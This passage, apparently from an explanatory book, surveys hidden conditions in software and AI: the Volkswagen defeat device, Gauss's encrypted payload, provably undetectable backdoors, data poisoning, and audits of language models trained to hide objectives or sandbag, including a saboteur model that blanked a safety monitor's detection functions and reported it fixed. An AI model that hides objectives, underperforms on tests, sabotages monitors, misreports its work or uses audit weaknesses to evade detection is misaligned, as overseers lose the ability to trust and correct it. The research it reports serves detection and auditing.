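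The best evidence about who started the cheating is in emails and accounts of meetings. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement, its engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was pure cycle-beating (cheating on the test cycle) and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the planned American diesel. That autumn, engineers objected to the device and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November 2006, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

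The email is especially good evidence because the engineer wrote it years before any investigation and had no reason to make the function sound worse than it was. The account of the meeting probably depends on the memories of people who had to explain their own conduct. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, had pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*.

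The plea agreement also explains why Volkswagen's engineers wanted the steering-wheel check. Exhaust parts were failing in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road. They used the steering wheel to tell the road from the laboratory more accurately, so that the cheating would stop damaging the cars. A senior supervisor approved the check in April 2013, before the road tests became known within the company. Contag and colleagues point out that the check appeared in software from December 2014, when California was already investigating Volkswagen. Someone who knew only that might suppose that the company was trying to hide the device better.

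The reasons for cheating also differed between engines. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general stated that the particulate filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when Volkswagen needed it to last 120,000. In the larger Audi engines, the device saved AdBlue, a liquid that the car injects into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. According to the plea agreement, using more AdBlue would have required a bigger tank and left less room in the boot. The code shows which exhaust treatment the car cuts back on the road, but it contains nothing about boot space.

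The plea agreement has weaknesses as evidence. Volkswagen negotiated the text. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that the company pleaded guilty to three felony counts in March 2017, so no court heard witnesses challenge the account. The agreement identifies people only by letters. It defines "supervisors" as senior employees below the management board, so it does not settle whether anyone on the board knew.

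Some of the evidence no longer exists. In 2012, two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the device. In August 2015, Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted files before an order to preserve them took effect, and some asked IAV staff to do the same. Because of these deletions, the absence of an email to a particular manager is only weak evidence that the manager did not know about the device.

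German courts have had to establish what individuals knew. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received the longest sentence, four and a half years. The trial took 174 days and heard about 150 witnesses, and Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* reports that the evidence remained contradictory. Engineers testified that they had warned of the consequences, while their superiors said nobody had ever raised anything illegal. The four see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

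The last large trial opened in Braunschweig in November 2026. It concerns more than nine million cars, according to onvista's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026). Prosecutors accuse the six defendants of, among other things, knowing about the device and failing to stop production and sales. Two defence lawyers rejected the charges on the first day, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, according to the news agency report *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. The court has suspended the case against Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, because of his health, and he denies any criminal responsibility. According to the same report, more than 30 people are under investigation for giving false testimony in the trials so far. After eleven years, the courts are still working out who knew of the device, which CurveDiff found in a copy of the software in about two minutes.

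### Gauss and the missing key

Kaspersky (2012), a Russian antivirus company, discovered Gauss while looking for programs that resembled Flame, another espionage program. The company recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. Gauss steals browser passwords, details of the infected computer and logins for online banking. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Looks for Help Deciphering Gauss Malware* adds that the victims were mainly in Lebanon and that the program targets customers of several Lebanese banks and of Citibank and PayPal.

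Kaspersky's analysts could read most of the program, but one module contained encrypted sections. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how the module tries to decrypt this payload using information from the computer it is on, and runs the result if the decryption works.

The module derives the key from the computer's own configuration. It joins the list of folders in which Windows looks for programs to the name of one of the folders where software is installed. It then passes the combined text 10,000 times through a hash function, the same kind of one-way function that a company could use to commit to a secret scoring formula, and uses the result as the key. This should produce working code on the intended computer, but it produces nothing usable on any other, where Gauss carries on stealing passwords.

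Davis Lu's sabotage code was easy to condemn because anyone could read the condition (his disabled account) and the consequence (locking everyone out). An ordinary program that attacks only computers with a certain folder would also have to contain the folder's name and the instructions for the attack. The Gauss file contains neither in readable form. Its analysts know what kind of information the condition uses, but not what value satisfies it.

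They can still guess. Suppose they collect a million plausible folder lists and a million plausible folder names. That makes 10^12 pairs, each of which needs 10,000 rounds of hashing, for a total of 10^16 rounds. A machine that does a billion rounds a second would finish in about 116 days. With a single round per guess, it would finish in about 17 minutes, so the repetition makes guessing much slower but does not prevent it.

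But the search succeeds only if the right pair is on the lists. Ten known folders can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and a real list may contain more than ten. If the target runs software written for a single customer, outsiders may never have seen the folder's name. When a search fails, the analysts learn only that the configurations they tried are wrong.

Kaspersky published what it had and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. Nobody appears to have announced a decryption, although a government that succeeded might well have kept it secret. Whoever has the target computer could probably decrypt the payload at once, but may not know that the computer was the target.

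Kaspersky's analysts drew some conclusions without being able to read the payload. They argued that the precautions pointed to high-profile targets, and noted that the payload was big enough to hold code for sabotaging industrial equipment, like that in Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The first inference is reasonable, since few people would go to this trouble over an ordinary bank customer. The second is much weaker, because a payload that size could just as well contain more spying tools. Kaspersky conceded that it did not know the payload's purpose.

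The readable parts of Gauss provided evidence about its makers. Gauss shared features with Flame, and the blog post *On Gauss* (2012) notes that both were linked to the same control servers. Shared servers are better evidence than similar code, because outsiders can copy code once it is public but can't easily use someone else's servers. The evidence connects Gauss to the group behind Flame but doesn't identify that group. The post also describes Gauss as government-issued, which is plausible given its targets and the effort involved, but the encrypted payload doesn't help to show which government.

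Kaspersky later found a similar lock in the tools of another espionage outfit, which it calls the Equation group. According to Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers*, one of these tools derives its key from an identifier unique to the victim's Windows folder. An investigator can decrypt the tool by reading that identifier from the infected computer but, as with Gauss, cannot decrypt it from a copy of the file alone.

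### What no program checker can do

Gauss's makers deliberately made it hard to read, but code analysis has limits even when nobody has hidden anything. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single method can correctly answer a given question about what a program computes for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

To see why, suppose a checker can determine, for any program, whether it will ever cheat on a test. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, cheats if the result is "honest", and never cheats if the result is "cheats". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

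Rice's theorem rules out only a universal method. A checker can still be right about thousands of programs if it is allowed to be wrong, or to give no answer, about others. CurveDiff, a checker of this kind, looks for a pattern in the code. It timed out on 20 images after seven minutes each and would have missed the Fiat timer, but it was very good at finding the Volkswagen device.

Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, and an engine control unit has a fixed amount. In principle, someone could check what the software does in every possible memory state. But a single kilobyte has about 10^2466 possible states, so this is impractical.

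The Gauss payload is still locked because there are too many possible configurations to test, even though anyone can test a given one in a fraction of a second. Finding the right one depends on computing time and luck. It isn't logically impossible, so Rice's theorem doesn't explain why the payload is still locked either.

Even a perfect checker, which is impossible to build, could not reveal what the initiator wanted, because it would only answer questions about the function a program computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. It would give the same answers for any two programs that compute the same function, even if their programmers wanted different things, as with the list of rejected postcodes. The steering-wheel check would work identically whether Volkswagen's engineers had added it to fool California or to save exhaust parts. Distinguishing these motives required an account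 of what the engineers discussed.

### Backdoors in trained models

A trained model contains only weights, so anyone looking for a hidden condition in it cannot search for a pair of curves or a suspicious folder name. Such a condition is called a backdoor, and an input that satisfies it is a trigger. For example, a bank might hire an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model works well in every test, but the firm keeps a secret that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

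Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor so that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. An auditor with unlimited computing power could still tell them apart, just as someone with unlimited time could unlock Gauss.

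They have one result for auditors with black-box access and another for auditors with the weights. The black-box result applies to any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Under that assumption, an auditor who can only send inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the honest and backdoored models differ. The result does not cover auditors who can look inside the model.

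The white-box result is stronger, because the auditor cannot detect the backdoor even with the architecture, the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. However, the result is also much narrower, because the proof covers only certain algorithms that train a simple model on top of randomly chosen features. The proof also assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

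The four researchers conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That goes further than their white-box proof, which doesn't cover most of the ways people train models today, including those used for large language models. The theorem also shows only that a skilled trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor people plant is undetectable. Because the white-box attack depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers, a client could block it by supplying those numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. For a large model, that proof would take a lot of computation.

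Another reply is to remove the backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern, whatever the model's internal structure.

In a simplified version, suppose the correct credit limit is three times a person's income plus twice their savings, and the bank knows the form of this rule but not the two multipliers. Someone with an income of 40 and savings of 10 should get 140, but their application contains a trigger that would make the model return 900. The bank picks two random numbers, say 7 and 25, and adds them to the income and savings. The model returns 211 for the altered application (47 and 35) and 71 for the random numbers alone. The difference is 140, the correct limit. The bank never sends the application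 that contains the trigger, and the attacker can't predict the two that it sends instead. If the model is occasionally wrong, the bank can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

The bank still doesn't know whether there was a backdoor or who put it there, but it can use the model safely. However, few important tasks have the structure this method needs. For example, nobody knows how to get the right answer about one photograph by adding and subtracting answers about others, so the method does not yet help with most of the models people worry about.

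A more common way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, where the attacker slips examples with false labels into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on this method when the backdoor's hidden condition reaches the model only through the labels of such examples. If a model can learn the condition from, say, 500 labelled examples, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training procedure and get a copy that recognises triggers about as accurately as the backdoored model does. If the condition is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

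Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, planting conditions that depended on a secret key. With an easy condition, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the condition both rose with the number of examples. With a hard one, both stayed at chance.

This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the condition enters through the random numbers, not the labels. An attacker who can edit the weights directly can also get around Kaneko's argument. The argument therefore protects best against an outsider who has contaminated the training data, and less against a dishonest developer, who also controls everything else.

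The defender also needs examples of triggers. Some methods search a model for inputs that set off strange behaviour. Kaneko found that the results of one such search could replace real examples when the condition was fairly simple, but the defender needed many more examples for complicated conditions. Otherwise, the examples have to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from an incident where somebody has already used the backdoor.

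## The auditing game: finding an objective hidden in a language model

The theorem on undetectable backdoors concerns what a skilled trainer could hide in principle. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment on what auditors can find in practice. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a language model with a secret objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Unlike a backdoor, which needs a trigger, this objective affected the model's answers to ordinary questions on many subjects. The teams had to work out what the odd answers had in common.

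### How the model acquired its objective

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as human raters would. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the reward model has a flaw, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such flaws. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, on machine-written documents that presented the flaws as facts, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, which would have made the audit too easy. So they also trained it never to give the real reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

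The researchers left five flaws out of the second stage to check what the model had learned. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to exploit the other five. This model exploited them too, because it had a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even when nobody had trained it to do so. Nothing else connected the behaviours, so the researchers concluded that its objective was to get a high score.

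### What the four teams had

The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of them also had a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to identify systematic flaws in reward models as the cause and list all 52 behaviours.

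The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. In the fastest win, a single researcher found the decisive training documents after 90 minutes. Four teams are too few to show how useful each tool is, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

### Questioning the model

The simplest technique is to give the model many different tasks, write down anything strange, and look for a pattern. Auditors soon noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked about the chocolate, the model gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. They also asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.

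Another technique, prefilling, lets the auditor write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. This can draw out an answer where the model would normally change the subject. One team began an answer with what looked like private notes on what to avoid mentioning, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

Auditors can also make the model write the user's messages. A chat model reads a conversation in which markers show whose turn it is. If the auditor stops the text where the user's turn begins, the model continues as the user. The concealment training had covered only the assistant's role, so the messages the model wrote as the user sometimes included pointed questions about the assistant's motives.

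This works only occasionally. In the original model, 1.2% of such samples revealed information about the flaws, compared with 11.4% when the auditor had the model complete a third-person description of a misbehaving assistant. To have a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample, an auditor would need about 250 samples at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one. The auditor would also have to recognise the revealing sample among the others, which is much easier for someone who already suspects reward models.

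### Searching the training data

The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. They could then read the list of flaws or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

Unlike keyword search, semantic search doesn't require the auditor to know which words to look for. Software converts the documents and the auditor's query into lists of numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar lists, and ranks the documents by how close their lists are to the query's. Anthropic found that the query "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" was enough to bring up the documents about reward models.

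But if an auditor starts from the odd behaviour and enters the chocolate omelette recipe as the query, the search returns other recipes, because it finds texts that resemble the query. The explanation for the chocolate doesn't look like a recipe, so the search misses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal activity. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each token. The model handles more ideas than it has numbers, so most of the numbers help represent several ideas at once, which makes them hard to interpret individually.

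The autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the list, x, into a longer list of "features", f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative, and then uses the features to build a copy, x̂, of the original. In a standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second penalises the features' total strength, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The penalty drives most features to zero.

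Suppose a model stores three ideas in two numbers. Cooking adds (1, 0), voting adds (0, 1), and flaws in reward models add (−1, −1). On one word in a recipe, the two numbers are (2, −1). Cooking at strength 3 and flaws at strength 1 produce this, with a total strength of 4. Cooking at 4, voting at 1 and flaws at 2 also produce it, but their total is 7, so the penalty on total strength favours the first combination. An auditor can then see that the word also involves flaws in reward models, which neither number shows by itself.

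The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers work out what each one means from the passages on which it is most active. The winning researcher gave the model sentences like the search query above and examined the features that became active. One of these features was most active on training passages about flaws in reward models.

The researchers first thought they had extracted hidden knowledge from the model, but semantic search with the same sentence worked equally well. The autoencoder did better on the omelette recipe. While the model wrote it, features for flaws in reward models were active alongside features for cooking. By switching the reward-model features on and off, the researchers could show that these features caused the chocolate to appear. Semantic search can't show this because it doesn't examine the model.

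Even so, Anthropic says its work does not settle whether such tools help in real audits. The autoencoder in the game was also trained on the documents about the flaws, so even the technique for examining the model's internals benefited from the developer's records.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, and released the resulting model for other auditors to practise on. They used Anthropic's documents but replaced its reinforcement learning with a simpler method, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the one that exploits more flaws. After this training, the model also more often exploited the five flaws that the training had left out. When they trained it only to copy high-scoring answers, the behaviour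 did not carry over to those five. The training method can therefore affect whether a model ends up with one objective or a set of habits.

It is less certain exactly which objective the model has. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) points out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. A model trying to please reward models would exploit the five flaws, and so would a model acting as these documents suggest a chatbot acts. The researchers' explanation is probably right, but they already knew what they had been trying to train.

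On the replica, the techniques that make a model speak as someone else produced revealing answers at a rate near zero when Sheshadri and colleagues ran each one 100 times. The third-person description had originally worked 11.4% of the time, and at that rate it would almost never fail 100 times in a row, so the difference is real. The invented user may not have done any worse than before, because at its original rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no revealing answer about 30% of the time.

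Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature linked to the flaws with a general-purpose autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. The feature was active where the model recommended a film for no reason or added a needless decimal place, and on the documents about the flaws. They already knew what they were looking for when they found it among the 20 features most active on the replica's own training prompts. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have passed over it. The researchers did not run a new auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

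### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't play the game again once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same challenge as Anthropic's human teams, with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and report that it wins 42% of the time. DAIR.AI's summary of the same work gives 13% "under standard settings", so the higher figure seems to depend on more favourable conditions. A companion agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

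A single model is a poor basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They also used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing. One trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the other also penalises answers that confess.

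The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, prefilling or speaking as the user, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
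| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Speaking as the user, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations already collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques helped only when a second model did most of the work of applying them. On its own, the agent did not use raw text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the audited model's responses, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway.

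Some tools made the agent worse. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time on those. The agent also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described its hidden behaviour, growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

Tools that read or alter internal activity could still help with particular models. The agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in plain language. But two of the techniques in which a second model writes the prompts reached 15 without using internal activity.

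The two kinds of access are more alike than their names imply, so these results contradict the case for giving auditors the weights less than they seem to. Raw text completion and speaking as the user both require control over the exact text the model reads, including the markers for each turn. Someone typing into a public chat window usually lacks that control, so the 35.5% is a better guide for them than the 58.0%.

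How a model learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anthropic's original model had learned about the flaws from documents, so its auditors may have had one of the easier cases.

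All these success rates also overstate how reliable the agent is, because an agent that succeeds on its tenth guess has made nine wrong ones. Since every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, the results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in an ordinary model.

### The game the auditors lost

In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they performed worse on tests than they could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A blue team of three or four people had to say which of the five were sandbagging.

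Cedar, a large model, answered like a much smaller one unless a string of otherwise unused symbols came before its system prompt. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed normally.

The red team also made the innocent models look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic in its reasoning. Yew was a small model with added layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model that performed poorly.

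The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading test transcripts, trying different prompts, and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for four of the models and at 25% for Cedar, and reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Only its verdict on Oak was correct, and partly for the wrong reason, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a general reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging.

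The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It showed Cedar one correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's performance rose so sharply that the team raised its estimate for that model to 96%. It also cleared Maple. It lowered its estimate for Oak to 49% because it ran out of time to try the same training on the hacking challenges. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

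Later tests showed that training on a single correct answer would have restored Oak's performance too. But this training sometimes improved the innocent models as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been holding back. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training removes any underperformance. Taylor and colleagues add that ten models (including five from a trial game) and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates.

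### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors did better when the models did not try to hide anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. They produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model with Petri, in which one model invents situations for the model under audit and another scores the result. A human auditor then had two hours to judge all five models and judged every one correctly.

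Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts had usually flagged the sabotage correctly, but they got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one of them, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return empty results, then reported the problem fixed.

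Petri's scores for an unchanged target model also depend on what the auditor model has read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) scored how readily coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a similar test, the average score rose in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this effect remained when the auditor saw only the abstract of the paper describing that test. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

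The codebase was meant to make the audit more realistic, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often an audit transcript was judged more realistic than a real one. Using real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. They found no significant change in cheating, but Slater and colleagues, using the same materials, saw it fall in three of four pairings of auditor and target. A low score from an automated audit could therefore mean that the model is honest, or that the auditor model set it the wrong kind of task.

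### Training as a test

A newer method uses the way training affected Cedar, but adds a comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five small models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their answers. One stops warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers also made five matching models without the hidden behaviour. Prefilling and speaking as another character did not distinguish the two groups, even with 100 answers per technique from each model.

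Their method tests for a behaviour that the auditor suspects. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of it and trains the model on them, but lets the training change only a small random share of the model's adjustable numbers. This limited training should produce the behaviour more readily in a model that already has it. To measure this, the auditor divides the strength of the behaviour after limited training by its strength after full training.

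The method separated the models with a hidden behaviour from the others. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted on purpose. Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the numbers free to change, this behaviour reached 64% of its full-training strength. Two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in Qwen, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero.

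An auditor must be able to train the model and already have some idea of what to look for. The method does not reveal what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false alarms or misses the behaviour. They also tried it on seven AuditBench models, but chose ones whose behaviour was already fairly clear, so it has not been tested on the harder ones.

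### What the winning teams had found

The teams in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong with their model, so they could keep looking until they found it. An auditor of an ordinary model must be able to conclude that nothing is there. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 8 of the 10 with a hidden objective and 99 of the 990 without one, so only about 7% of the flagged models have a hidden objective. Anthropic's game could not measure false positives because it did not include a model without a hidden objective.

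The winning teams also had access to the training data, which an investigator with captured weights would usually lack. This data is a record of how the developer made the model, and a small part of it explained the strange behaviour almost completely. Anthropic acknowledges that real cases may not be so convenient. The one team without this data lost, and its position was the closest to that of an investigator who has found a model of unknown origin.

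Even the winners learned only the model's objective, not the reason for it. The researchers had implanted it so that they could study audits, and the weights need not contain any record of that purpose, just as the lender's code contained no explanation for the list of rejected postcodes.

Asking the model about its origin could mislead an investigator. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained the replica to conceal its objective, it explained its odd answers by citing flaws in reward models that a University of Oxford study had supposedly revealed in December 2024. The replica described its objective fairly accurately but was wrong about where it came from. Anthropic's researchers had made up the flaws, and the replica was repeating its training documents. An investigator who believed it would look for the Oxford study and overlook the people who wrote those documents.

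### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

Outside these games, nobody can tell the auditor the right answer at the end. The security company CrowdStrike faced this problem with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model writes less secure code when its system prompt mentions certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

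CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version said only that the model was a coding assistant. Others added who the code was for, where that customer was, or both, though these details were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent each combination to the published model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It used the model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another language model graded the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

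With no additions to the prompt, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor industrial control systems. A fairer test would compare a control system in Tibet with a control system that has no stated location. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so the gap is about 20 answers. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large in one or two of the 120 other versions. The broader pattern is more convincing, since CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

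The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. There was no filter between CrowdStrike and the model, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code gets worse, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate these groups with bad things in general, which could have affected the code it writes. Researchers have seen similar effects, which they call emergent misalignment, when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour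 made it behave badly elsewhere.

The test results fit both this explanation and deliberate sabotage. The effect is small, and most of the code for Tibet was no worse than usual, so it seems an ineffective way to do harm. But a careful saboteur would want an effect small enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Testing more prompts would give a more precise measurement of the effect but would help little in deciding between the two explanations.

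DeepSeek's training data might settle whether sabotage or CrowdStrike's explanation is correct. Examples of insecure code written for Tibetan or Uyghur customers would make sabotage much more likely, while data containing only political material would make CrowdStrike's explanation much more likely. DeepSeek has published the weights but not the data, so outside auditors are in much the same position as the team that lost Anthropic's auditing game.

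## Identifying the model behind an anonymous chatbot or disputed weights

CrowdStrike knew it was testing DeepSeek-R1, and it had the weights. Someone who gets messages from a scam chatbot usually has only the conversation, and doesn't know which model is writing or what instructions its operator gave it. In other cases the weights are public, but outsiders doubt the developer's account of where they came from. In both situations, investigators look for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern in the outputs or weights that can identify a model or system prompt.

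### Recognising a model by its style

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried to identify chatbots by having a "detective" chatbot hold ordinary conversations with them. The detective never asked strange questions or tried to extract the hidden instructions, because a scammer who noticed such probing could evade it.

The researchers combined six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 40 system prompts. Twenty of the prompts specified a tone or style, such as concise, cheerful or diplomatic, and the other 20 were shortened or reworded versions of five of those. The detective talked to the resulting chatbots about 70 topics, from reporting a lost credit card to persuading a friend to join a charity run. This produced 240,000 transcripts, each labelled with the model and prompt used.

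Their classifier for naming the model counts words and short runs of letters, giving more weight to those that are rare in other conversations. It also uses about 30 measures of style, such as commas per 100 words and average sentence length. Training sets how much each measurement counts for or against each model. Given a new conversation, the classifier calculates a total for each of the six models and picks the model with the highest.

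The method picked the right model 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, from conversations averaging about five replies. It could even distinguish between two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, though it attributed 5% of the smaller model's conversations to the larger one.

The 98% accuracy applies only when the true model is one of the six. If a scammer uses a seventh, the classifier still wrongly picks one of the six. The test conversations also came from the same pool of prompts and topics as the training conversations, and none of those prompts told the chatbot to deceive anyone, so accuracy on a real scam could be lower.

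A longer list of candidates makes the first problem less likely. *DistDNA* (2026) reports a test on 106 online services that provide language models, in which the best method correctly identified 208 of 212 new samples. But each sample consisted of 80 responses to a fixed set of 20 prompts, and the researchers had already collected reference responses from every service. An investigator could collect these for services that anyone can buy, but not for a model that a criminal group had fine-tuned for itself. A scammer might also notice a "victim" who sends 20 unrelated prompts several times each.

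Knowing which model a system uses can help a defender choose better tests, because tricks for getting around a model's safeguards often work on one model and not another. To identify the customer account using the model, an investigator still needs the vendor's logs.

### Recognising a known system prompt

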